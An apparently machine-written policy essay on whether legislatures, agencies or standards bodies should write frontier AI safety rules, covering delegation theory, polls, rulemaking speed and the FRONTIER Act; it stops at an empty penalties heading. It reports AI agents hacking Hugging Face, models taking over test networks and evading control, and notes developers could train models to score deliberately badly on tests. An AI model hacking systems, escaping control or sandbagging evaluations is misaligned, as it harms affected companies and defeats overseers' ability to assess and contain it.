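# Who should write fast-changing AI safety rules: legislatures, agencies or standards bodies

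## What is being delegated, and what makes delegated rules legitimate?

AI safety rules require companies to build, test and release artificial intelligence systems in ways meant to prevent serious harm. The rules discussed here apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a small number of companies develop. Legislatures can write these rules themselves or hand part of the work to government agencies or to private organisations that specialise in technical standards. Delegation means that a legislature gives another body the power to make or enforce binding rules.

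Legislatures have long left unelected bodies to write most of the rules for aviation, medicines and banking. AI strains this arrangement because the technology changes so quickly. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, calls this the pacing problem, arguing that a framework that suited GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, would have needed substantial revision for its successor, GPT-4. Delegation may help rules keep up, but it also moves decisions further from anyone voters can remove from office.

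### Statutes, regulations, guidance and standards

Four kinds of document do most of the work, and they differ in who writes them, whom they bind and who can change them.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature, by vote | Everyone within its terms, including the agencies that enforce it | The legislature, by passing another statute |
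| Regulation | An agency or minister, using powers that a statute grants | The companies and people whom the statute allows it to cover | The agency or minister, through the procedure the law requires; the legislature can override it |
| Guidance | An agency, to explain how it reads the law or plans to enforce it | Nobody outside the agency, as a matter of law | The agency, often quickly and with little formality |
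| Technical standard | Expert committees in a standards body, usually a private organisation | Nobody, until a law, regulation or contract adopts it | The standards body |

Courts can strike down a regulation that goes beyond the statute authorizing it, and in countries such as the United States they can also strike down a statute that breaches the constitution.

The table understates the force of guidance and standards, which can determine what an industry does even when they aren't legally binding. An agency will probably enforce the law according to its published reading, so a company that ignores that reading takes a risk. Customers and insurers may also ask why a company ignores a widely used standard.

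### A rule about hacking

One example is a rule that a developer must test how well a frontier model can hack into computer systems before releasing it, and must hold the model back if the safeguards against misuse are inadequate. Such hacking has already happened. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

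The rule fits in a sentence, but nobody could apply it as it stands. Someone first has to choose a test and decide which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets, and whether testers switch off its safeguards to see what it can do without them. Someone also has to set the score above which the developer must act. These are technical questions, and a person who has spent years breaking into networks will answer them better than a legislator.

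What counts as "inadequate" is a different kind of question, because the answer depends on a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Suppose the test consists of 100 simulated company networks, and a model breaks into 40 of them. Engineers can estimate what that model might do to a real hospital, but they have no special standing to decide whether the country should accept that risk in return for the model's help in writing code and finding flaws before attackers do.

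In practice the two kinds of question are hard to separate, because choosing a numerical limit involves a value judgement. No test is exact, so a low passing limit will hold back some harmless models and a high one will let through some dangerous ones. Whoever sets the limit decides which mistake to make more often, even if the document calls that decision a calibration.

Thomas describes a similar case involving biological risk instead of hacking. If a model scores above a threshold on a risk test, its developer must submit results from further tests, and poor results lead to more safeguards or a blocked release. Thomas would have a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body supervised by a government agency, write these rules. The companies' own body would draft the threshold as well as the tests, so it would propose how much risk the public runs, subject to the agency's approval.

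### Why legislatures delegate

A legislature could try to settle all these points by statute. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, list four common reasons for delegating power instead. They study bodies that hold some specialised public authority but are neither elected nor directly managed by elected officials, such as central banks, regulatory agencies and standard-setting boards.

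The obvious reason to delegate is expertise. Few legislators could design a hacking test, and fewer could tell a good one from a bad one. An agency can, in principle, hire people who can do both. Thomas points out that much of the relevant knowledge sits inside AI companies, as trade secrets or staff know-how, and that government rules on hiring and pay make those staff hard to recruit. The need for expertise therefore supports delegation but doesn't show that a public agency is the right recipient.

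Legislatures also delegate to save time. They can set the general terms of a policy and leave another body to deal with specific problems as they come up. In the example, legislators would not have to pass a new statute each time newer models made the old test outdated.

The third reason to delegate is credible commitment. A legislature may promise to keep dangerous models off the market, then back down when a popular product from a large employer fails the test shortly before an election. Companies and the public can foresee this, so they discount the promise. Handing the decision to a body that does not face voters makes the promise easier to believe. Governments that want to commit their successors to low inflation set up independent central banks for the same reason.

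Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist known for work on European regulation, took this argument furthest. According to Thatcher and Stone Sweet, he held that legislators with an acute commitment problem sometimes create a trustee, a body with broad and open-ended authority to govern in their place. The European Union's Court of Justice is a trustee when it interprets the EU's founding treaties, because its rulings bind the governments that set it up. An AI regulator under an ordinary statute would be weaker than a trustee, because the legislature could rewrite its powers at any time.

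The last reason on the list is to avoid blame. Legislators who know that a policy will anger an important group may prefer that somebody else announce it. Holding back a model that millions of people are waiting for would be such a decision.

These motives do not all lead to the same design. Thatcher and Stone Sweet expect legislators to grant wide powers and keep weak controls when they want to lock in a policy, and to keep strong controls when they want to leave their options open. A legislature regulating AI plausibly wants both a firm promise that dangerous models will stay unreleased and tests that change every few months. These aims may be partly compatible, because the promise concerns the level of risk, while the need for constant revision mostly concerns the tests.

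Delegation also has a price, which political scientists call agency loss: the gap between what the legislature wanted and what the delegate does. An agency might set the passing limit too generously because its officials hope to work for AI companies later. It might equally set it too strictly because no official wants to explain a cyberattack. Thatcher and Stone Sweet describe the delegate's room for manoeuvre as a subtraction:

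zone of discretion = powers the legislature grants − controls the legislature keeps

Shrinking the zone of discretion reduces agency loss, but it also reduces the benefit of delegating, since an expert who must ask permission for each change can't act quickly or independently. Thatcher and Stone Sweet also caution that good reasons for creating a body are no evidence of how it will perform, which is easy to forget in debates about AI regulators.

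### Three sources of legitimacy

A developer that has to hold back a product worth billions will ask what gives the rule-maker the right to stop it. In the standard picture of parliamentary democracy, which Thatcher and Stone Sweet set out, voters give authority to legislators, parliament gives ministers their powers, and statutes set how much discretion officials have, with courts as a check. On this view, an agency's hacking test is legitimate because the agency's authority can be traced back to an election. But this chain of delegation is long, and voters who dislike the test have no direct way to hold the person who chose it to account.

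Political scientists therefore look for other sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf, writing mainly about the European Union, distinguished two, using terms borrowed from systems theory. Input legitimacy comes from participation, meaning that citizens choose lawmakers and can make demands on them. Output legitimacy comes from solving problems effectively. In 2013 Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on what happens in between. It covers whether the process works, whether decision-makers answer for their decisions, whether outsiders can see what is going on, and whether those with an interest get a hearing.

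The running example shows how these can conflict. If Congress wrote the test and the passing score into a statute, authorisation by voters would be as strong as possible. But a year later the test might be too easy to reveal much about new models, and Congress would have to legislate again. If an agency published a draft test, took comments from companies, security researchers and the public, and answered them, the process would be fairer and somebody might spot a flaw, but new models would arrive before it finished.

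Publishing a safety test can make its results less accurate, because a developer that reads the test in advance can train its model to do well on it, or to do badly if a low score is what gets the model released. Keeping the test secret protects its accuracy but prevents the public from checking whether it is any good.

At the far end, a private committee of AI company engineers could revise the score overnight. That might produce the most accurate test, but voters would have almost no say in it, and the engineers would be grading their own employers' products.

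Schmidt (2019), *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, is directly relevant to that last arrangement. Schmidt argues that participation and good results can sometimes make up for each other, so that people tolerate a distant rule-maker who gets things right. Schmidt considers process indispensable too, but argues that a good process will rarely persuade the public to forgive bad policy or a lack of say, while an incompetent, corrupt or biased one damages confidence however good the policy is. If that holds for AI, a committee with a conflict of interest would have trouble even when its score was correct, because outsiders would have no reason to believe it. Schmidt's evidence comes from the EU, where citizens do not directly elect a government, so the relative importance of participation, results and process may differ in a national system. Scholars of American administrative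 law also dispute how much legitimacy procedure can create by itself.

### The right to rule, and belief in it

"Legitimacy" can mean that a rule-maker has the right to be obeyed, or that people believe it has that right. Either can exist without the other. For example, a lawfully created agency may be widely hated, and a company founder may enjoy great public confidence without any authority to set rules for competitors.

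Philosophers mostly argue about the right to make rules. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reviews several of their positions, of which David Estlund's is the most awkward for experts. Estlund holds that it is a fallacy to infer that people may give orders because they know better. Designing the best hacking test, for example, does not give an engineer the right to decide how many hospitals the country should put at risk.

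Joseph Raz's view is more favorable to delegates. He held that an authority is legitimate when following its directions helps people do what they already have reason to do. A developer already has good reason not to release a tool for attacking hospitals, and a well-made test helps it act on that reason better than its own guesswork would. Raz's argument depends on people being able to judge the authority's track record. That would be difficult with a new AI regulator, because it would start with no record and because prevented disasters are hard to observe.

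Belief in a body's legitimacy also matters for a more practical reason, because bodies that lose public and political support can lose their powers. Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022), in *Reversing delegation?*, observe that issues delegated to central banks, agencies and courts remained political. Elected officials have challenged these institutions' legitimacy and sometimes tried to take the powers back.

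### Whom the public trusts to regulate AI

Polls measure belief, and US polls show wide support for something close to the hacking rule. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that, of 1,690 US adults surveyed on 18 and 19 June 2026, 89% supported independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported federal authority to block the release of a risky system.

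*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults conducted between 24 and 27 September, found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cited the poll in December as the new Congress prepared to take up AI, but the poll's figures predate the November elections. Claims Journal reported that, the day before Quinnipiac published the poll, President Trump announced a deal in which AI companies would police themselves through voluntary measures.

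It is much harder to say who the public thinks should write the rules, because the answer depends on the options offered. A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December 2025 asked who should oversee AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that voters split almost evenly between the tech industry itself (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), with 11% choosing the president. The poll did not offer an independent expert body or a new agency as an option.

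Navigator Research asked people in October 2026 to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, got 33%. AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI when the Harvard CAPS/Harris pollsters raised the idea. None of these results alone shows that the public has settled on a regulator.

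Poll results also depend on wording. Fox News asked again on 15–18 May 2026, this time letting 1,002 registered voters rate each body separately. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that 54% wanted the tech industry to have a great deal of responsibility, against 51% for the federal government and 39% for the states. This would support self-regulation if voters took "responsibility" to mean the power to write rules, but they may have taken it to mean the duty to answer for harm. Other polls make the second reading more likely. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% thought the companies had designed them mainly to benefit themselves, and 9% thought they were mainly meant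 to protect the public.

Elected politicians do not inspire much confidence on the subject either. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month in which most voters said the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough. Even so, when Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in a safety dispute between government and AI companies, 49% chose the government and 16% the companies.

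Many of these opinions are probably weakly held. In the same survey, 35% were unsure who should have the final say, and 56% did not feel familiar enough with a dispute between the government and the AI company Anthropic to say whom they trusted more to judge a model's safety. The questions also covered AI regulation as a single job, so someone who wanted independent experts to design the hacking test and Congress to decide how much risk to accept could not have said so.

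## How fast do AI, statutes, regulations and standards each change?

The pacing problem is a claim about relative speed, so checking it requires evidence about both AI and the rules that govern it. Release dates and test results show how quickly AI changes. Legislative records and studies of agencies show how long the rules take to write.

### New models and broken tests

The pace of AI is easiest to measure by counting model releases. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts flagship language models from seven developers, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. It lists 8 in the rest of that year, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026, or one every eight days on average in that half-year. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), counted only OpenAI and Anthropic flagships and found 14 between the start of 2026 and 22 September, or one every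 19 days. Models also leave the market quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for 14 October.

The number of releases is a poor measure of danger, though, because a developer can call a small improvement a flagship. Tests of what models can do are more informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, has run a series of tests directly relevant to the hacking rule. It builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and records whether a model can take one over without human help.

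In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a test range made up of a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimates that the range would take a person 20 hours to complete. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed AISI's other range, which no model had solved before.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the UK's AI minister said the government had not expected a model to solve it until 2027. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. OpenAI began rolling out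 GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and released GPT-6 Astra only eight weeks later, on 3 September, according to Jozefiak's *How Stale Is Your AI?* (2026).

AISI switched off the models' safeguards and put no human defenders on the network, so an ordinary customer attacking a well-run company would get worse results than these. But AISI regards the results as a lower bound on what the two models can do.

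Forecasts have quickly gone out of date too. AISI estimates how long an expert would need for the hacking tasks that models can reliably complete. In November 2025 it thought this time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then beat that projection as well. Over four years, doubling every 8 months produces a 64-fold increase, while doubling every 4.7 months produces a roughly 1,200-fold increase. Neither figure is a sensible prediction for 2030, but an official who starts drafting a test now has to guess at something in that range or beyond it.

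### How long statutes take

Legislatures can act quickly. California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, began as a bill in January 2025. The governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The same senator had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Counting from that first attempt, California took about 20 months to get a signed law.

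The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to become law. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and the technical standards meant to support it have taken even longer. The Commission's proposal, written before ChatGPT existed, included no specific duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, so a faster process might have produced a law that left out the systems people now worry about most.

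### How long regulations take

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced 16 US regulations from start to finish for *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). They took just over four years on average, ranging from eight months for a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule on electronic shareholder forums to nearly 14 years for a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on drug labelling for physicians. Agency averages ranged from just over one year at the SEC to seven at the FDA. GAO picked the rules at random from a few agencies and warned that they don't represent all rulemaking. It found that agencies kept little data on where the time went.

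Workplace safety rules have been slower. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that standards issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration between 1981 and 2010 took from 15 months to 19 years to develop, and more than seven years on average. Experts and officials blamed added procedures, shifting priorities and an unusually demanding standard of court review. AI rules could face similar delays, but they won't necessarily, because a new AI statute need not set such a demanding standard of review.

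Many administrative lawyers say that federal rulemaking has "ossified". They argue that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements to notice-and-comment rulemaking (publishing a proposal, taking comments and answering them) that agencies can't issue needed rules in a reasonable time and often try to avoid making rules at all.

Two political scientists tested whether procedural requirements slow federal rulemaking, an effect called ossification, and mostly did not find it. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and concluded that procedures do not unduly delay agencies and may even speed up some rules. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, collected every notice-and-comment rule that the Department of the Interior proposed or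 issued from 1950 to 1990 and compared the years before and after 1976, when ossification had supposedly set in. They found that the department was still issuing many rules after 1976, and fairly quickly, and called the evidence for a serious or widespread problem "mixed at best".

Pierce (2014), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Interior study measured only the time from proposed rule to final rule and left out the earlier drafting, when agencies try to make a proposal strong enough to survive a lawsuit. GAO's timelines support this objection. The 16 rules GAO examined spent an average of about 2.6 years in preparation and 1.6 years between proposal and final rule, so measuring from the proposal leaves out about three-fifths of the time.

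Pierce also objected that most Interior rules are uncontroversial, whereas ossification affects rules with large economic stakes. He says studies that include drafting time put the total at six to eight years. Other estimates are lower. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) describes a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen in which economically significant rules took about 2.5 years from their first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In *Ossification's Demise?*, Johnson found that EPA rules generally took 1.5 to 2 years to finalise, but cautioned that the agency might have been keeping its most contentious decisions out of rulemaking, which would make the process look faster than it is.

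The two sides are partly describing different rules. An agency can finish a routine rule in a year or two. A rule that lets an agency hold back a product worth billions would be new, technical and almost certain to be challenged in court, so Pierce's cases are the closer comparison. Four years is a reasonable working estimate for such a rule, though it could take much less time or much more.

Agencies can also choose to go faster. *A Race for the Regs*, using federal data from 1997 to 2014, found that agencies finish rules sooner when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and sooner still when a statute sets a deadline. Pierce notes that agencies rarely meet such deadlines, but even a missed deadline may speed up their work.

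### How long technical standards take

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. Most of that time goes to building agreement, as a committee of experts works through successive drafts and the national bodies comment and vote. Having a private body write the rules therefore does not guarantee speed, and a committee that skipped these steps would lose the consensus that makes an ISO standard credible to companies and governments in many countries.

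### Counting the releases that a rule would miss

The table below combines the two sets of dates to give a rough measure of the mismatch. The middle column uses Segreto's count, as if each document had come out at the end of June 2026. The right-hand column projects forward the pace that 新智元 found for OpenAI and Anthropic. The 180-day row represents the kind of deadline Congress sets when it wants an agency to hurry.

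| Time needed to write the document | Flagships from seven developers during the period ending June 2026 | Flagships from OpenAI and Anthropic at their 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|
| Four years (regulation) | At least 67 | About 77 |
| Three years (ISO standard) | 59 to 67 | About 58 |
| 180 days (fast regulation) | 23 | 9 or 10 |

The four-year figure in the middle column is a minimum because Segreto's count begins in March 2023. The three-year figure is a range because the yearly totals don't show which 2023 models came out in the second half of that year.

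A new release does not necessarily make a rule obsolete. Most of these models would have fitted comfortably under whatever rule was in force, so the numbers are better read as how many times someone would have had to check whether the rule still fit. Faster rulemaking helps, but it can't keep a fixed test current. An agency that began a 180-day rule in early June 2026 would have finished around 1 December, when AISI announced that its hardest range had been beaten.

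### Which parts of a rule go out of date

Fortunately, the parts of a safety rule age at very different rates.

| Part of the rule | How fast it ages | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Months | Once every new model solves a test, it no longer distinguishes between them |
| Pass mark | Months | A score has meaning only for a particular test |
| Compute threshold | Perhaps a year or two | Developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation |
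| Duty to test before release | Very slowly | It does not depend on how models work |
| Who decides | Slowly | It depends on politics and the constitution more than on technology |
| Penalties | Slowly | A fixed fine loses force as companies grow, while a share of revenue keeps pace |

Tests in other fields also become outdated. 新智元 describes ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that humans solve completely. The best model scored 0.37% when the test launched in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with specially built supporting software.

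A hacking test that has become too easy can make a safety rule too strict rather than too lenient. Suppose the rule blocks any model that breaks into more than 40 of 100 simulated networks, and every new model breaks into all 100. The regulator then has to stop all releases, including those that pose little extra risk, or ignore its own threshold. The threshold has become useless, even if the public's tolerance for risk hasn't changed.

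Compute thresholds fail differently. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Legislators like these numbers because a developer can estimate its computation before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But computation is only a stand-in for capability, and better algorithms weaken the link between them. If researchers halve the computation needed for a given ability every *h* months, then:

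computation needed after *t* months = computation needed today × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training a model to be dangerously good at hacking takes 2 × 10^26 operations today, and that the requirement halves every year. The first such model is at twice California's threshold of 10^26. A year later, a developer could build its equal with exactly 10^26 operations. After four years, the length of a typical contested rulemaking, 1.25 × 10^25 would be enough. That is an eighth of the threshold, so the law would not cover a model as dangerous as the one that prompted it.

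Some evidence suggests that capability spreads downwards in this way. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models able to run on consumer hardware reach frontier performance within a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months. Neither finding isolates the effect of better algorithms, because developers of smaller models may also train them on the output of larger ones, and some open-weight models are themselves very large. The cause hardly matters to a regulator relying on a threshold, as long as models below the threshold have the capability.

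The same threshold can also cover too many companies. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. As computing power becomes more plentiful, more companies will cross 10^26, some with models far behind the frontier.

### The case against haste

A rule written early to keep up with AI is based on poor information and can be hard to remove. Companies hire staff and build systems around it, and those that have already paid to comply may not want it relaxed for newcomers. Amending it takes another round of the slow process that produced it.

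Colorado is a mild example. It enacted a broad AI law in 2024, mostly concerned with discrimination by automated systems, then delayed it in 2025 and rewrote it in 2026, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). The rewrite shows that a legislature can correct itself within two years, but companies spent that time preparing for duties that then changed.

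Agencies can use speed for their own benefit rather than the public's. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), an analysis of more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus, found that agencies rush to finalise rules when the political climate favours them and stall when it doesn't, which weakens oversight by Congress, the president and the courts. An AI agency that could issue rules very quickly would have the same temptation and more opportunity to act on it.

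In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock accept much of the case for waiting. They argue that governments should hold off on heavy regulation while building the ability to regulate well: reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, staff who can test models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. That capacity takes years to build, so they argue that a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

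AISI's record gives this argument some support. The UK founded the institute in 2023. When a model beat The Last Ones in April 2026, the institute already had people who could design a harder range, whereas a new body would have had to hire them first.

The proposal is weaker on how a government would turn capacity into action. Winter and Bullock say that their measures would place only negligible burdens on AI companies, which is easier to believe of a reporting duty than of mandatory testing. A government with excellent testers but no power to act on their results would still have to pass a statute or spend years writing a regulation after the testers warned of a danger. To respond within months, it would need legal authority beforehand, so legislators would have to decide how much power to grant before they knew exactly what it would be used for.

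## Which decisions should the statute itself make?

The hacking rule contains five decisions: which developers it covers, what harm counts, how much risk is acceptable, which test to use, and what the penalty is for breaking it. Elected legislators have the best claim to decisions that depend on values, while decisions that go out of date within months need somebody who can act faster. Some decisions are hard to assign because they depend on values and also go out of date quickly.

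One attempt to divide them is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows the bill pending in committee. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write regulations, receive incident reports and license private evaluators. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The provisions discussed here come from the July text and may change.

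### Who the law covers

Legislators have good reason to decide for themselves whom the law covers, because that determines who pays for compliance and who risks a fine. The Act has three tiers, and each includes the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
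| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed evaluator to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

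The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months, and a developer must meet both to enter a higher tier. A start-up that had spent $12 billion on AI and earned $40 million would stay in the bottom tier. It would not have to write a safety framework or publish a report on a model it used only internally.

The sponsors want to spare small companies. In a statement, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that tying coverage to substantial investment lets smaller innovators build new technology instead of dealing with red tape. The spending test alone would spare them. The revenue test mainly adds an exemption for well-funded companies that don't yet have much revenue.

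### A dangerous model below the threshold

The Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider at least every two years whether an increase was warranted.

In the earlier invented example, the computation needed to train a model that is dangerously good at hacking starts at 2 × 10^26 operations and halves every year. After two years it is 5 × 10^25, half the Act's threshold. A developer that trained such a model with that much computation would have no duty under the Act to assess it, publish anything about it, or tell the government if it escaped control. Even a very large developer would have none of these duties, because they apply to frontier models, which the Act defines by computation alone. The government's emergency powers would not cover the model either, unless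 it was derived from a larger one already under an order.

The definition does close one loophole by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer that used another 6 × 10^25 operations to improve this model would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and cross the threshold. The definition doesn't mention the computation that a larger model uses to generate training data, which is one way for smaller models to catch up.

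The restriction seems odd given the Act's own criteria. The Under Secretary must aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms. Those advances are usually a reason to lower the thresholds. If the Under Secretary concluded that the law was missing dangerous models, they could publish that conclusion but could not act on it.

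There are reasons to allow only increases in the threshold. As computing power gets cheaper, more harmless models will cross 10^26. Raising the threshold also frees companies from duties. Lowering it would impose duties, backed by daily fines, on companies that Congress had left alone, and that decision arguably belongs to elected legislators.

But a threshold that is too high is harder to correct than one that is too low. Companies burdened by a low threshold will ask Congress to raise it, while few people have a reason to notice that a threshold is too high until a model causes harm. Congress could instead set a range, say 10^25 to 10^27, and let the Under Secretary move the threshold in either direction within it. Companies could then see from the statute how far the law might reach.

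### What harm counts

The definition of harm should age much more slowly. Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
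- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

None of this depends on how models work, so a legislature can write it once and leave it alone for years.

Where to set the threshold is a value judgement, and this threshold excludes a lot of harm. Suppose criminals use a model to attack 300 hospitals one after another, and each attack does $5 million of damage. The damage would total $1.5 billion but fall below the threshold unless the attacks counted as a single incident. Legislators may reasonably accept that, since a definition covering every harm would turn a law about catastrophes into a law about software in general. An agency that made the same choice by quietly revising a definition would be harder to defend.

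Even so, events can overtake a bill before Congress votes on it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the six sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. The July text's broad definition of catastrophic harm already included evading control. Its detailed list of topics for a developer's framework fit the incident less well, because it covered protecting a model from thieves and responding to incidents but did not mention keeping a model contained.

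### How much risk is acceptable

The Act's answer is that safeguards are acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Independent verification organisations, the licensed evaluators in the table above, would apply this standard to very large developers. The Act gives no formula, but the simplest reading compares expected values:

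anticipated benefit > probability of catastrophe × harm if it happens

Suppose a hypothetical model is worth $20 billion a year to its users and might enable an attack costing $100 billion. It passes if the yearly chance of an attack is below 20%. The standard permits more danger from more useful models, and much of that danger falls on people who never use them.

Congress might want this, or it might prefer a ceiling on risk that no amount of benefit can override. Elected legislators ought to make that political choice openly. An exact ceiling in the statute would probably achieve little, though, because evaluators cannot reliably tell a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of disaster from a one-in-1,000 chance. Congress could instead state the principle, including whose losses count, and require an agency to explain how it turns that principle into test scores. The Constitution limits how vague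 such a principle can be.

A bigger gap is that no provision of the Act directly requires a developer to meet the standard. A very large developer must hire an evaluator, respond to its recommendations within 14 days and publish a redacted copy of its report. If the evaluator still thinks the safeguards are inadequate, the developer may get bad publicity but has no automatic duty to stop, unless the danger is imminent enough for an emergency order. The Under Secretary's regulations on corrective action might create that duty, but the Act itself lacks the second half of the hacking rule, which would require a developer to hold back a model with inadequate safeguards.

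### Which test, and by when

The choice of tests is the easiest decision to leave out of the statute, because tests go out of date fastest. Under the Act, each large developer picks its own risk thresholds and explains in its framework how it assesses models against them. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, but it is unclear how demanding those requirements could be. They must address at least the topics listed in the Act, so an ambitious official might try to add particular tests. However, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the rulemaking authority "narrow".

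Regulations on three subjects are due within 180 days of enactment: the minimum requirements for frameworks, the licensing of evaluators, and the criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is large enough to trigger further duties. All must go through notice-and-comment. The office that would write them doesn't exist yet, and the federal rules that GAO traced took four years on average, so some of these would probably be late.

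Late licensing rules would delay the evaluators' assessments, which can begin only after the Under Secretary has licensed an evaluator. If the framework rules were late, large developers would still have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment, so the first ones might not have to meet any detailed government standard. The Act requires a yearly review of the framework rules but sets no review date for the other two sets of rules.

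Funding would also matter here. In June the same two lead sponsors released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. According to a question-and-answer sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the draft would have authorised $100 million a year, up from $15 million, for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. It would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal government scale allows. The July bill authorises no comparable sum.

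Congress can decide when testing must happen, whether testers switch off the safeguards, and who sees the results, all without choosing the test itself. The Act is weak on timing because it lets a developer publish its report on a new model when it releases the model. People outside the company may not learn that the model did alarmingly well on a hacking test until customers already have it.

### What penalty applies

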